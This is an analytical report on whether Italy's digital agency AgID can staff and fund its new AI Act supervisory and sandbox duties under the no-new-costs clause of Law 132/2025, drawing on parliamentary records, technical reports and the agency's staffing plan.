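# Staffing and funding of AgID's AI tasks under the no-new-costs clause of Italy's Law 132/2025

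## What the law asks of AgID and what it forbids spending

Law 132 of 23 September 2025 is Italy's framework law on artificial intelligence. It accompanies the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, which applies directly in every member state, grades AI systems by risk and leaves each government to choose the national bodies that will enforce it. In Law 132, Italy's Parliament gave most of the enforcement work to two existing agencies and required them to do it at no extra cost to the state. Critics doubt that one of them, AgID, can do so, but the government maintains that it can.

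AgID, the Agenzia per l'Italia digitale, is the technical agency that digitises Italian public administration for the Prime Minister's office. The Monti government set it up in 2012. Its staff write technical rules for public IT systems and supervise the companies that issue electronic signatures and digital identities. The other agency is ACN, the Agenzia per la cybersicurezza nazionale, which the Draghi government created by decree-law in June 2021 to handle national cybersecurity.

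### AgID's tasks

Article 20 of the law, in the text printed by the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), the state's official gazette, divides the work. ACN supervises AI systems on the market, inspects them and imposes penalties, and it is Italy's contact point for the EU. The central bank and the regulators for securities and insurance keep their own role for certain financial uses of AI. AgID's share is as follows:

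- It promotes the innovation and development of AI, except where cybersecurity is concerned, which is ACN's field.
- It defines the procedures for the "notification, assessment, accreditation and monitoring" of conformity assessment bodies, the organisations that check whether high-risk AI systems meet the AI Act's requirements, and it carries those procedures out.
- Together with ACN it sets up and runs regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings in which developers test AI systems before release. The two agencies must consult the Ministry of Defence on systems with military uses and the Ministry of Justice on systems for the courts.

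AgID has much more control over the size of some of these tasks than others. Article 20 sets no volume or deadline for promotion, so the agency could do a lot of it or very little. A sandbox is harder to run on a small budget. The AI Act requires the authorities in charge to guide and supervise the participants and, at the end, to write a report on what each one did and learned. Small firms are also meant to get in free, apart from exceptional costs, which limits what the agencies could charge.

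The rest of the law gives AgID smaller duties, each light on its own but still requiring staff time. Under Article 19, AgID helps the Prime Minister's office coordinate and monitor the national AI strategy, and the office must send Parliament the results every year. AgID and ACN must both agree to the strategy, which a committee of ministers approves at least every two years. Until the AI Act is fully in effect, the Ministry of Justice must consult both agencies before it authorises AI in the ordinary courts (Article 15). AgID's director general also sits on a new coordination committee with ACN's director general and the head of the government's digital department.

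### What a notifying authority does

The second item on the list makes AgID Italy's notifying authority. A notifying authority vets the organisations that test AI systems, and outsiders largely decide how much of this work there is. Under the AI Act, some high-risk systems must be checked before sale by a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a member state has designated and notified to the European Commission. Articles 28 to 39 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, set out the procedure.

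The process starts when an organisation established in Italy applies to AgID, describing the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system it claims to be competent in. It attaches a certificate from the national accreditation body (in Italy, Accredia) if it has one, and otherwise must send all the documents AgID needs to verify its competence. AgID's workload therefore depends on both the number of applicants and how many of them have a certificate. The AI Act lets a member state give the job of assessing and monitoring these organisations to its accreditation body, but Article 20 of the Italian law gives both tasks to AgID.

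AgID then assesses the applicant, which must have legal personality, independence from the companies whose systems it will examine, competent staff, a quality management system, adequate cybersecurity and liability insurance. The people who decide on notification must be different from those who carried out the assessment, so a single application occupies at least two sets of staff.

If the applicant passes, AgID designates it and notifies the Commission and the other member states through an electronic register. They have two weeks to object if the file relies on an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other documents. If nobody objects, the organisation can start work as a notified body.

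AgID must keep checking, with no end date, that a notified body meets the requirements, and the body must report relevant changes. If AgID has good reason to think the body no longer meets them, it must investigate without delay, hear the body's views, and restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation if the failure is serious enough. It must then work out what happens to the certificates the body has already issued, and report its findings to the Commission and the other member states within three months. Such a case could occupy a small team for some time, and AgID could not schedule it in advance.

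Legislative Decree 179 of 7 October 2026 sets out the Italian side of this. The explanatory report on the draft, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), describes AgID's core functions in much the same terms and adds others. AgID is to sign agreements with the market surveillance authorities, which inspect AI systems on the market, so that they can share data and respond quickly to serious incidents. It is also to promote coordination with its counterparts in other member states.

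### The clauses on money

The main restriction is Article 27, the no-new-costs clause (*Clausola di invarianza finanziaria*). Under it, carrying out the law "must not give rise to new or greater burdens on public finances", and the public bodies concerned must use the "human, equipment and financial resources available under current legislation". The only exception is Article 21, a small spending item for the Foreign Ministry.

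For AgID, the most important phrase is "available under current legislation", which refers to the resources that existing law allows the agency to have, rather than those it has on a given day. An Italian agency has an authorised staffing level (*dotazione organica*), the number of posts it may fill, and it may employ fewer people than that. Article 27 therefore lets AgID increase its headcount by filling vacant posts, if existing law already authorises and finances the hiring. AgID can also move people from other work. It cannot use its new AI duties to justify more posts or a larger state transfer.

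Article 20 creates Italy's AI authorities but contains no estimate of what they need and no source of funds. Its only financial rule is that members of the coordination committee receive no pay, attendance fees or expenses. The article omits the no-new-costs formula, which is a little odd because the drafters included it in the provisions on the national health agency's AI platform (Article 10), the labour ministry's observatory (Article 12), public administrations that use AI (Article 14) and a committee of ministers (Article 19). The omission makes no practical difference, because Article 27 covers the whole law.

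In Article 24, Parliament delegated to the government the power to write the decrees that adapt Italian law to the AI Act, including those that give AgID and ACN their powers. Under paragraph 6, these decrees too must create no new financial burdens, and the administrations must comply using the resources they already have.

Without Article 24(6), the government might have used the decrees to fix the funding gap. Under Italian budget law, when a subject is too complex to cost in advance, the government can work out the cost of each decree as it adopts it, and can issue one with new costs once another law has provided the money. Enabling laws often restate this procedure next to their no-new-costs clause, but paragraph 6 does not. A decree that gave AgID new posts at the state's expense would probably have gone beyond what Parliament delegated, and the Constitutional Court can strike down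 a decree for that reason. Fees paid by applicants are a different matter because they bring in money.

### What the law does pay for

Article 21 authorises €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for experimental projects that apply AI to the Foreign Ministry's services for citizens and businesses. Like a typical funded provision in Italian law, it sets an amount, the years in which the ministry may spend it, and a source, which is a matching cut to the Foreign Ministry's share of a reserve in the Economy Ministry's budget. No article makes such a provision for AgID.

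Article 23 authorises investments of up to €1 billion in companies working on AI, cybersecurity, quantum technologies and telecommunications. The money comes from the Fondo di sostegno al venture capital, a fund that Parliament created in the budget law for 2019. A state-backed asset manager, now called CDP Venture Capital, invests it. The €1 billion is a ceiling on the use of money the state had already committed, not a budget for Italian AI policy, so Article 27 needs no exception for it.

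None of the fund's money can pay for supervision, such as the salary of an official who reads applications from conformity assessment bodies. Article 23 allows the fund to take equity or near-equity stakes in small and medium-sized firms with high growth potential, and in larger innovative ones that might become "national technology champions". The article gives ACN and the Prime Minister's digital department unpaid seats on the investment funds' governing bodies, but it does not mention AgID.

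### How a no-new-costs clause works

Article 81 of the Italian Constitution requires every law that creates new or greater costs to provide the means of covering them. A government that wants to give an agency more work must therefore either estimate the cost and say where the money will come from, or declare that there is no new cost. A no-new-costs clause is that declaration, written into the law as a binding instruction.

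The declaration needs evidence behind it. Law 196 of 2009, the general law on public accounts, requires the government to attach a technical report (*relazione tecnica*) to bills and draft decrees with financial consequences. The responsible administrations write it and the Economy Ministry checks it. Paragraph 6-bis of Article 17, which Parliament added in 2016, deals with provisions declared cost-free. For these the report must:

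- assess the effects of the provision;
- give data that support the claim of neutrality;
- state how much money already in the budget the administration can use for the new purpose, if necessary by reprogramming it, and which budget units hold it.

The same paragraph prohibits the use of a no-new-costs clause for compulsory spending, which includes salaries and pensions. So Parliament could not create new salaried posts at AgID under such a clause.

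The Constitutional Court took a similar position before the paragraph existed, in judgment 115 of 2012 on a law of the Friuli-Venezia Giulia region. It accepted that an administration may sometimes absorb a new task by using its existing money better, but held that the legislator must demonstrate this in economic and accounting terms.

To meet paragraph 6-bis, a technical report would have to identify an amount in AgID's budget, show that the agency can spare it, and connect it to the work of a notifying authority. Stating that AgID will perform its new functions with existing resources would not be enough, because that only repeats the clause.

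Article 27 is a provision of ordinary law and governs only the implementation of Law 132. It does not itself bar Parliament from funding AgID later through the annual budget law, a decree-law that Parliament converts, or a separate act that raises the authorised staffing level. Any such measure would need financial cover under Article 81 of the Constitution, like all other spending. Whether AgID stays at its present size therefore depends partly on Article 27 and partly on whether anyone in government or Parliament proposes more funding.

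### Chronology

The law took sixteen months to pass, and the decree that gives the agencies their powers followed about a year later. The parliamentary dates come from the record that the Gazzetta Ufficiale prints after the law.

- **20 May 2024:** the government presents the bill to the Senate, where it is Senato della Repubblica's *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale* (2025), a bill formally linked to the budget package.
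- **20 March 2025:** the Senate passes it at first reading.
- **25 June 2025:** the Chamber of Deputies passes it with amendments, which sends it back to the Senate.
- **17 September 2025:** the Senate gives final approval.
- **10 October 2025:** the law enters into force. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *La nuova legge italiana sull’IA* (2025), a law firm's memorandum, Italy is the first EU state with a framework law on AI.
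- **10 June 2026:** the cabinet gives preliminary approval to the draft of the 2026 decree.
- **3 July 2026:** the government sends the draft to the Senate.
- **7 October 2026:** date of the decree, three days before the twelve months that Article 24 allowed are up.
- **23 October 2026:** the decree enters into force, as Studio Cataldi's *L’attuazione italiana dell’AI Act* records.

In his July covering letter, which the Senato della Repubblica printed with the draft decree, the minister for relations with Parliament, Luca Ciriani, asked the committees to begin at once although several opinions, including AgID's, were still missing. The government had by then settled its position on money. A draft technical report from June, published by Affaritaliani (2026), refers to a no-new-costs clause in the decree, under which AgID would carry out its new functions.

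## The government's case that AgID can absorb the work

The government made its case in the technical report on the 2026 decree, which is public in two versions. Affaritaliani published the earlier version, titled *Relazione tecnica*, in June 2026. It accompanied a draft decree of 53 articles. The later version went to Parliament on 3 July with a draft of 51 articles, and the Senato della Repubblica printed it together with an explanatory report. The July version is official, but the June version sets out the argument more candidly and clearly.

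In June the argument had four steps:

1. AgID's new functions are "homogeneous, complementary and consistent" with those it already has.
2. The skills it needs are therefore already in the agency, "at least in part".
3. AgID can get more out of those skills by coordinating its offices better and rationalising what they do.
4. It can therefore take on the new tasks gradually, without an "immediate structural adjustment".

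By July the drafters had kept the claim of similarity word for word and stated the rest more confidently. They dropped "at least in part" and pointed to a specific unit of the agency, which qualifies and supervises providers of trust services and electronic identity. In the text that the Senato della Repubblica printed, this unit has "highly specialised" staff and technical functions "substantially analogous" to the new ones. The drafters replaced better coordination with the "reallocation and optimisation of existing resources", using procedures and infrastructure already in place. They also removed the words "gradually" and "immediate", and now state that AgID will do the work with what it has.

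### How close the existing work is

The whole argument depends on the resemblance between the old work and the new, and as far as procedure goes the resemblance is real.

The EU regulates trust services, such as electronic signatures, seals and time stamps, under the 2014 eIDAS Regulation. A company that wants to offer "qualified" services, which carry the strongest legal effect, must first pay an outside auditor to check that it complies with the regulation. It then sends the audit report to AgID, which decides whether to grant qualified status and adds successful applicants to a public list. The company must pass a new audit at least every two years. AgID can also audit it at any time and can withdraw its status. AgID similarly accredits and supervises the companies that issue digital identities for SPID, Italy's public login system.

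Much of the procedure for notified bodies resembles work AgID officials already do. In both cases AgID checks a file, registers the successful applicant, supervises it indefinitely and may have to withdraw its status. AgID has the templates, the IT systems and people who know how to run a contested procedure, all of which a new agency would first have to acquire.

The government could also argue that few organisations may apply to AgID, although the drafters do not make this argument. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, most providers of high-risk systems check their own compliance. Outside bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already need third-party checks under other EU laws. If only a handful of organisations apply, a small team might be enough. But the drafters do not estimate the number of applicants, so it is impossible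 to tell whether they considered this.

The resemblance is weaker in what AgID has to judge. For trust services, the national accreditation body, Accredia, vets the auditor, the auditor examines the company, and AgID reads the auditor's report and decides about the company. For AI, AgID has to vet the auditor, which is closer to Accredia's role in the existing system than to AgID's. Staff who have read many audit reports probably know what a poor auditor looks like, but deciding whether a laboratory can properly test a facial recognition system takes knowledge of AI.

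Article 28 of the AI Act requires a notifying authority to have enough competent staff with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law, including the supervision of fundamental rights. The trust-services unit presumably covers information technology and some of the law. The drafters mention no expertise in AI in their passage on AgID. The phrase "at least in part", which they removed, therefore seems to have been a fair description.

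The July passage also cites the wrong law. To show that the new functions fit AgID's existing remit, it cites Article 7 of Decree-Law 82 of 2021, the law that set up ACN. In the June *Relazione tecnica*, the same citation appeared in the paragraph on ACN, so someone probably moved it by mistake while revising. The July report also still opens by describing a decree of 53 articles. AgID does supervise trust services under other laws, so the error does not make the argument false, but the government offers no other legal reference for AgID's remit.

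The comparison with trust services does not extend to the regulatory sandbox. Under the draft, AgID and ACN set up an operating group with equal numbers from each agency. The group screens applications, selects projects, approves the test plans and monitors the tests, partly through logs and audits. On cost, the drafters write only that the two agencies will pool their existing infrastructure and professionals.

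They do provide for some outside help. The operating group is to bring universities or research centres into individual projects that need a specialist assessment. Universities and public research bodies may also lend professors, researchers and technical staff to AgID and ACN for up to three years to support the sandboxes, within the institutions' ordinary budgets. These secondments are probably the most concrete relief the draft offers AgID, because they could bring in AI specialists whom the agency does not have to hire. However, they depend on universities being willing to lend staff, and they don't help with the notifying work.

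### Whether Accredia shares the load

Accredia could take on much of the notifying work. Article 13(5) of the draft decree lets AgID use it to assess and monitor conformity assessment bodies. Accredia already assesses laboratories and certification companies and charges them fees. If it also assessed the applicants for AI work, it would largely answer the hardest technical question before their files reached AgID. AgID would still have to make the decision, notify the Commission and handle any suspension or withdrawal.

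This would largely fix the weak point in the comparison with trust services, so it is strange that the government does not use it. The technical report printed by the Senato della Repubblica describes Article 13(5) as a "merely procedural" form of cooperation with market surveillance authorities and does not mention the accreditation body.

The provision is also only an option. Accredia may well end up doing part of the work, but the draft does not oblige it to and sets no price or timetable.

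### The admission of limited resources

The June *Relazione tecnica* claims that the new functions resemble the old ones and that AgID can absorb them. Between these two claims, it admits that the "enduring limitedness" of AgID's human and financial resources forces the agency to rationalise and prioritise constantly. It says this shows the need, "already raised several times", for AgID's authorised staffing level and resources to grow along with its responsibilities. Later, when explaining why AgID should receive the proceeds of the fines it imposes, it refers to "persistent staff shortages".

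The July technical report contains neither statement, and according to it AgID has the specialised staff for the job. But the explanatory report, which the Senate printed in the same file, still gives AgID's persistent staff shortage as the reason for giving it the fines.

An agency can be understaffed overall and still have a good trust-services unit. According to the June draft, AgID could start without more staff but would need more as its responsibilities grew. That forecast is coherent, but AgID must monitor notified bodies for as long as they operate, and the no-new-costs clause continues to apply throughout. The decree has no provision for adding the staff AgID would later need.

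The claim about prioritising is harder to reconcile with the admission. According to the June draft, AgID already prioritises constantly because it has too few people. The drafters then relied on further prioritising to free up time for AI. AgID may still be able to free up some time, but an agency that has had to economise for years has probably already made the easy savings.

The July version has a similar problem. If AgID moves people from trust services to AI, either the unit had time to spare or the supervision of signatures and digital identities will suffer. The drafters do not say which, or name any activity that AgID would cut back. The unit's existing work is also growing, since a 2024 revision of the eIDAS Regulation added several new types of trust service.

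### How the government treats the other authorities

For ACN, too, the government argues that the new functions resemble the old ones, but it also cites growth. According to the explanatory report printed by the Senato della Repubblica, ACN's annual appropriations and specialised staff have both risen steadily since 2021. A Prime Minister's decree of 29 September 2025 allows ACN's authorised staffing level to reach 669 in 2026.

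The three financial supervisors could draw on their own funds if AI work turns out to be expensive. The Bank of Italy has an autonomous budget, for which the drafters cite the EU treaties. Consob, the securities regulator, and IVASS, the insurance regulator, cover their costs with levies on the firms they supervise.

The drafters give no figures for AgID's headcount, authorised posts or budget, or for the number of people in the trust-services unit on which the argument depends. The only funding they identify is the fees that notified bodies will pay for AgID's checks on them and the fines it imposes, which AgID will receive.

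The technical report doesn't state how many people work at AgID, though that number was presumably available. The omission is conspicuous because the report gives specific figures elsewhere. To show that schools can absorb AI training, it cites 146,743 classrooms converted for digital teaching and 909,454 teachers and other school staff trained. For a committee on financial education, it cites the exact budget line that pays for the committee's activities.

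The passage on AgID therefore lacks both the supporting data and the budget amount that budget law requires. It does name a unit, which improves on the June draft and on just repeating the no-new-costs clause. But nobody outside the government can check whether the unit has room for more work without knowing its size and workload.

The State Accounting Office, the part of the Economy Ministry that verifies technical reports, still approved this one. It recorded a "positive" result in a single sentence, without giving reasons. The government can fairly answer any criticism by pointing out that the office responsible for checking the report was satisfied.

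### What ministers and AgID said

Ministers defended the decrees mainly on policy grounds. *Intelligenza artificiale, il governo vara la cornice italiana* (Federica Meta, 2026) reported that when the cabinet gave its preliminary approval on 10 June, Alessio Butti, the undersecretary for innovation, called the decrees a leap in quality for the government's policy and said that AI "serves the Republic" and does not replace it. Butti's remarks support having the framework but do not address how AgID is to staff its part. In his covering letter to Parliament, the minister Luca Ciriani argued that the rules on schools, health, work and justice, and on the authorities' powers, had to come into force as soon as possible.

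AgID's own view is harder to establish because its opinion was missing. Ciriani promised to forward it when it arrived, along with those of ACN, the data protection authority and the Unified Conference, which represents the regions and local governments. The words "having obtained the opinion" of AgID in the draft's preamble are a placeholder. The same preamble also records the opinions of parliamentary committees that had not yet seen the text, and leaves the date of the final cabinet meeting blank.

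At least one of the missing opinions followed quickly. Pasquale Stanzione, president of the data protection authority, told a Chamber hearing in July that the authority had issued its opinion (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*, 2026). Deputies also heard from ACN's deputy director general, Nunzia Ciardi, on 22 July, according to noze's *AG 421* (2026), a company blog post.

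It is unclear whether AgID delivered an opinion before the decree appeared in the Gazzetta Ufficiale on 8 October, the date given by Studio Cataldi. This would be useful to know because AgID can best judge whether it has enough staff. The June draft described the need for more staff as "already raised several times", presumably by AgID itself.

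## The critics' case that the agency is under-resourced

In Parliament in 2025, the opposition argued that Italy was spending too little on AI. Its speakers mostly meant money for research, companies, training and local government. The narrower objection, that AgID itself lacks the means to do its job, has stronger support in the AI Act, which requires member states to give their authorities enough staff and money, and in a draft technical report of June 2026, in which the government admitted that AgID was short of people.

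Critics often also object that AgID and ACN answer to the government and so should not supervise AI that the government may use. That problem needs a different remedy, because more staff would not make AgID less answerable to the Prime Minister, and an independent authority could still be understaffed.

### What the opposition said about money

The Democratic Party (PD), the largest opposition party, published a dossier on 25 June 2025, the day the Chamber passed the bill by 136 votes to 94 with 5 abstentions. The first criticism in Deputati PD's *DDL sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2025) is that the bill lacks adequate resources and is essentially cost-neutral, while France has made €100 billion available for AI. The French figure, which President Macron had announced that February, consisted mostly of private and foreign investment in data centres and companies, so it is no guide to what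 a state should spend on a supervisor such as AgID.

The PD argued that using AI in public administration to speed up procedures and improve services was a worthy aim, but would remain a list of good intentions unless the state provided money and new staff, which the bill did not. As evidence it cited the south, especially Campania, Sicily and Calabria, where nearly a third of municipalities were bankrupt or close to it. The PD was referring to offices that use AI, though the same reasoning would apply to an agency that receives new duties and no new posts. Its complaint about the supervisory authorities concerned their independence and a "spezzatino" (stew) of divided powers.

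Anna Ascani, a PD deputy, had separated the two complaints in the same way when the Chamber's transport and industry committees began examining the bill on 16 April. According to the Chamber's record of committee business (Camera dei deputati, *Bollettino delle Giunte e delle Commissioni parlamentari*, 2025), she wanted the bill thoroughly revised, "starting with the financial" side, and more public money for generative AI. She then called the choice of AgID and ACN "another weak point" because neither is independent.

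Emma Pavanelli of the Five Star Movement (M5S) told the same meeting that the bill provided only €300 million, which was "absolutely insufficient" compared with what countries such as Estonia, France and Germany were spending. Andrea Caroppo of Forza Italia, one of the two rapporteurs, replied that €300 million was far from small, given that the whole Italian AI market was worth €1.2 billion in 2024.

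The government and opposition were arguing over whether this sum was large enough, but it was not in the bill. Earlier in the meeting the other rapporteur, Beatriz Colombo, had correctly said that the bill provided €300,000 a year for two years for the Foreign Ministry. The minute-taker may have garbled the figure, but Caroppo's comparison only works in hundreds of millions. The amount he defended would have been a quarter of the market, while the actual amount was about 0.05% of it.

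Replying for the government, Undersecretary Alessio Butti disputed that other countries were investing much more than Italy, since one has to consider the period over which they spread the money. He also pointed to large sums already allocated to training. On the choice of authorities, Caroppo said the government wanted to avoid multiplying them and fragmenting their powers. He was answering the complaint about independence, but his point also has some bearing on resources, because a new authority would have needed its own managers, offices and posts. Nobody at the meeting asked how many people AgID had or how many it would need.

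The Senate's final debate, on 17 September, followed much the same lines. In Senato della Repubblica's *Resoconto stenografico* (2025), the verbatim record:

- Luigi Spagnolli, of the Autonomies group, objected that the bill had no funding for AI in public administration, especially local government, where France was investing tens of millions.
- Marco Lombardo of Azione compared the €1 billion for investment in companies with the 200 billion that China was spending.
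- Antonio Nicita of the PD thought that a mere billion showed how little the government believed in innovation. The PD had also proposed a new authority, because it found the planned structure too complicated to produce quick and binding decisions.
- Enrico Borghi of Italia Viva did criticise how one of the authorities selects its staff, but he meant ACN.

The rapporteurs and the government waived their right to reply. Butti had told the Senate committees in July that the bill was a starting point for later measures (Senato della Repubblica, *Commissioni 8ª e 10ª riunite*, 2025), but he did not promise that any of them would fund the authorities.

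### Attempts to change the no-new-costs clause

Deputies filed 383 amendments in the Chamber committees. One, by Giulia Pastorella of Azione, would have deleted Article 27, the no-new-costs clause, though this would not have given AgID any money. On 20 May the committees' presidency ruled the amendment inadmissible because it removed the guarantee that the bill was cost-neutral.

Francesca Ghirra of the Green and Left Alliance proposed amending Article 14, on AI in public administration, to provide for recruiting specialists in technological infrastructure, data protection and the use of AI. The money would come from a later law or from a fund created by a future budget law. The presidency ruled this amendment out too and, after an appeal, confirmed its decision on 27 May. It explained that Article 81 of the Constitution does not allow Parliament to put off finding the money.

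These rulings were strict but conventional. The presidency rejected even a capped tax credit for AI companies, because the cost fell in 2026 and the proposed funding cover in 2025. To be admissible, an amendment for AgID would have needed full cover, as Article 21 has for the Foreign Ministry. The short descriptions printed by the Chamber of Deputies do not mention AgID in any of the proposals rejected for lack of cover.

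When one of the other amendments gave public bodies extra work, the presidency let it through on the assumption that they could do the work with their existing resources, as Article 27 requires. Nobody had to check whether this was true. A deputy could therefore propose a new task for AgID without costing it, but had to find the money for any new official's salary. The clause thus made it easier for Parliament to add to AgID's workload than to its staff.

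On 12 June the committees rejected all the amendments to Article 20. The rapporteurs and Butti had opposed them as a block, and the minutes give no reasons. Pavanelli's amendment would have involved other authorities in the system, which she argued would benefit citizens, especially minors.

When the bill returned to the Senate, senators could no longer reopen the clause, because they could debate and amend only what the Chamber had changed, and the Chamber had left Article 27 unchanged. They could have amended Article 20, which the Chamber had altered, but nobody proposed any amendments on the floor. The Senate's budget committee had already given an opinion that raised no obstacle to the bill.

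All this happened a year before the government published its argument that AgID can absorb the work, so the critics were not responding to it. It is unclear whether the parliamentary committees raised AgID's staffing when they examined the draft decree in summer 2026.

### The unions and an unsigned memorandum

Four union confederations, CGIL, CISL, UIL and UGL, appeared together before the Chamber committees on 6 May 2025. They shared fifty minutes, according to the list of that day's hearings, Camera dei deputati's *Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025). An unsigned memorandum from the hearing, *Nota in merito al disegno di legge contenente disposizioni e deleghe* (2025), comments on the bill article by article.

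The text's repeated calls to involve employers' and workers' organisations suggest that a union wrote it. Of the four confederations, CGIL and CISL submitted papers under their own names. CGIL's *Audizione presso le Commissioni riunite IX e X* (2025) objects to the breadth of the power delegated to the government, and CISL submitted a memorandum (2025). The author is therefore probably UIL or UGL, but the text doesn't show which.

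The memorandum's only comment on Article 27 is that the lack of funding for anything except the Foreign Ministry's projects is "un limite", a shortcoming. This comment applies to the law in general. The memorandum's concern about Article 20 is that the work of the two authorities might overlap and clog the system. The author recommends checking, once the system is running, whether a single body would be better.

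Overlap would matter more to an agency that cannot hire, because it could not replace the hours its staff spent duplicating ACN's work. But the memorandum does not make this argument or discuss AgID's staff.

It does say that much of Italy's public administration works inefficiently, partly for lack of staff, and suggests that wider use of AI could help. If anything, this supports the government, because an agency whose staff work faster with AI tools can take on more work without hiring. The official record of the hearing lists only the speakers and times, so it contains no government reply to these comments.

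### The duty to provide adequate resources

The AI Act gives critics a better argument than any comparison with France or China. Article 70(3), as adopted in 2024, obliges each member state to provide its national authorities, including notifying authorities such as AgID, with "adequate technical, financial and human resources". These authorities must have enough staff permanently available, with expertise that includes AI technologies, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, and health and safety risks. The state must also review these needs every year.

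Two other articles set similar requirements for AgID's main tasks. Article 28(7) repeats the staffing requirement for notifying authorities, and Article 57(4) requires member states to ensure that authorities allocate sufficient resources to the regulatory sandboxes they run. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 has since amended the Act, so anyone relying on these provisions in a dispute would need to check the current wording.

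An EU regulation takes precedence over national law, and the duty in Article 70(3) falls on Italy as a state. It therefore seems clear that Italy cannot use its no-new-costs clause as an excuse if AgID turns out to have too few people. The stronger claim, that the clause itself breaches the AI Act, probably fails.

The EU AI Act requires an authority to have adequate resources, but they need not be new. Italy could comply in any way the no-new-costs clause allows, such as by filling vacant posts or using Accredia. How much is adequate also depends on the number of applicants, which the government's drafters did not estimate.

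The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar question about Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, in case C-240/15 (2016). EU telecoms law also required states to give their regulators adequate financial and human resources, but the court held that Italy could apply its general limits on public spending to AGCOM. By analogy, a critic of Article 27 would have to show that AgID cannot do its work properly, and could not rely on the clause alone.

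The clause still makes the duty harder to meet. Suppose an annual review finds that AgID needs ten more AI specialists. AgID can recruit them if it has ten vacant posts and the money to fill them. Otherwise, Article 24(6) rules out using a decree under Law 132 to fix the shortage, and Italy would be in breach until Parliament passed and funded a separate measure.

Borrowed staff may not fully solve the problem either. The university secondments in the draft decree are temporary, but the AI Act requires staff who are "permanently available". This could mean permanent employees, in which case secondees would not qualify, or only that someone competent must always be there, in which case a steady supply of secondees would be enough.

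The legal argument depends on AgID having too few suitable people for the work it will receive, which the critics did not establish in 2025. They cited no figures for its staff or its expected workload. Their best evidence is still the admission in the June 2026 draft, but it describes the agency as a whole rather than the unit that will handle notified bodies.

### Italy's reports to the Commission

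Article 70(6) of the AI Act should eventually produce better evidence. It requires each member state to report to the European Commission on its authorities' financial and human resources, "with an assessment of their adequacy". The Commission passes the reports to the European AI Board, made up of member states' representatives, which can discuss them and make recommendations. The recommendations would not bind Italy, but the Commission could separately bring infringement proceedings against a state that left an authority without the resources to do its job.

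Under the 2024 text, the first report was due by 2 August 2025, and the next is due two years later. Law 132 did not enter into force until October, so a report submitted on time would have had to assess AgID's resources before the agency was legally the notifying authority.

It is unclear whether Italy sent such a report. The Act does not require the Commission or the member states to publish these reports, so a critic in Parliament might have to ask the government for a copy. The request would be worth making because the report must state what resources AgID has and why they are enough, which the government left out of its technical report on the 2026 decree.

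## AgID's staff, budget and new sources of income

Many of the figures that the government left out of its technical report are in AgID's *PIAO 2026-2028* (2026), the integrated plan in which an Italian public body sets out its goals, organisation and staffing. AgID published the plan in January 2026 and updated it in June, but the update changed only how performance is measured, so the staffing chapters predate the draft decree.

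AgID also writes in the plan that staff shortages currently prevent it from working effectively and efficiently, and that it has repeatedly asked for a higher authorised staffing level. AgID's account is at odds with the July technical report, although most agencies would like more posts.

### People in post

AgID is authorised to fill 128 permanent posts. The plan's chapter on organisation still lists 130, but AgID seems to have lost two of them in the same year that Parliament made it an AI authority, when it applied a staffing cut from the budget law for 2025.

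On 31 December 2025 it had 99 people on its permanent roll, which left 29 vacancies. Four of the 99 were on secondment elsewhere or on leave. AgID fills some of the gap with borrowed and temporary staff:

| Group | People | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff working at AgID | 95 | |
| Managers from other administrations | 7 | They hold vacant management posts |
| Official on ordinary secondment | 1 | |
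| Staff on a special secondment scheme | 24 | The law allows up to 40; their home administrations pay most of the cost |
| Fixed-term staff | 20 | 19 work on the EU-funded recovery plan |
| Self-employed experts | 35 | 22 of the contracts ended that same day |

Without the experts, that makes 147 employees, over a third of them borrowed or temporary. There is no equally detailed count for 2024, but AgID recorded 34,907 staff working days that year and 36,610 in 2025. At about 250 working days a year, this implies roughly 140 people in 2024 and 146 in 2025, so the agency grew slightly.

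AgID took on much of its temporary staff for other work. The 22 experts whose contracts expired were improving the accessibility of public digital services. The fixed-term officials remain from a group of 67 that a 2021 decree-law allowed AgID to hire for the recovery plan, with separate funding. Parliament could have included a similar provision for AI in Law 132 but did not.

### Who could do the AI work

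AgID does not say how many of its people work on AI. The plan divides the staff among 15 units, none of them named after AI, although AI is the first of the three priorities that AgID agreed with the government for 2026.

The plan does help show the size of the "highly specialised" unit on which the government's argument depends. AgID divides the work on trust services and digital identity between two offices. The office for qualification, regulation, identity and the digital wallet has 10 employees, including its manager and an assistant. The office for supervision and security has 11, supported by five outside experts. The government may have meant either office or both, so the unit has between 10 and 21 employees.

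This is enough to assess a few applications a year, if the staff have time. They probably have little in 2026, because Italy has until 24 December to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet that meets EU rules, and AgID has to run the procedures for qualifying and checking it. The name of the office with 10 employees includes the wallet. The work should ease somewhat after the launch, though AgID will then have to monitor the wallet.

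AgID could move only a limited number of people to its AI tasks from elsewhere in the agency. Legal affairs, accounting, human resources and internal IT have 61 staff in total. Some of the lawyers and IT staff could presumably help with notified bodies, but the accountants could not judge whether a laboratory is competent to test a biometric system.

### Why AgID cannot simply fill its vacancies

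The no-new-costs clause lets AgID fill vacant posts, but only three of its 29 vacancies, all for officials, were still uncommitted at the start of 2026. According to the staffing tables annexed to the plan (AgID's *Valore finanziario dotazione organica al 31.12.2025*), 16 of the others are for hires that the government authorised earlier, three are for promotions, and seven are the management posts that borrowed managers hold.

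AgID also needs a hiring budget, which comes from the salaries of people who have left. Four officials left in 2025, so AgID has €153,610 for hiring in 2026. It plans to spend nearly all of this on permanent posts for two officials on secondment and on one manager, who will fill a post now held by a manager on loan. These hires would make the staff more stable but not larger. For 2027 AgID plans to hire four IT specialists, as many people as it expects to lose in 2026, and for 2028 it plans no hires.

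The 16 earlier authorisations are more useful. Three are transfers of people already on secondment at AgID, which leaves up to 13 newcomers, 11 of them through public competitions that opened in December 2025. They may take a while to arrive, because AgID took until 2025 to complete the hires that the government authorised in May 2023.

AgID will go from 147 employees to about 137 if all 13 new staff arrive, the 19 recovery-plan contracts end and four permanent staff leave as expected. This is a rough estimate, and extending the recovery-plan contracts would change it. But on its present plans, AgID is more likely to shrink than to grow as its AI work begins.

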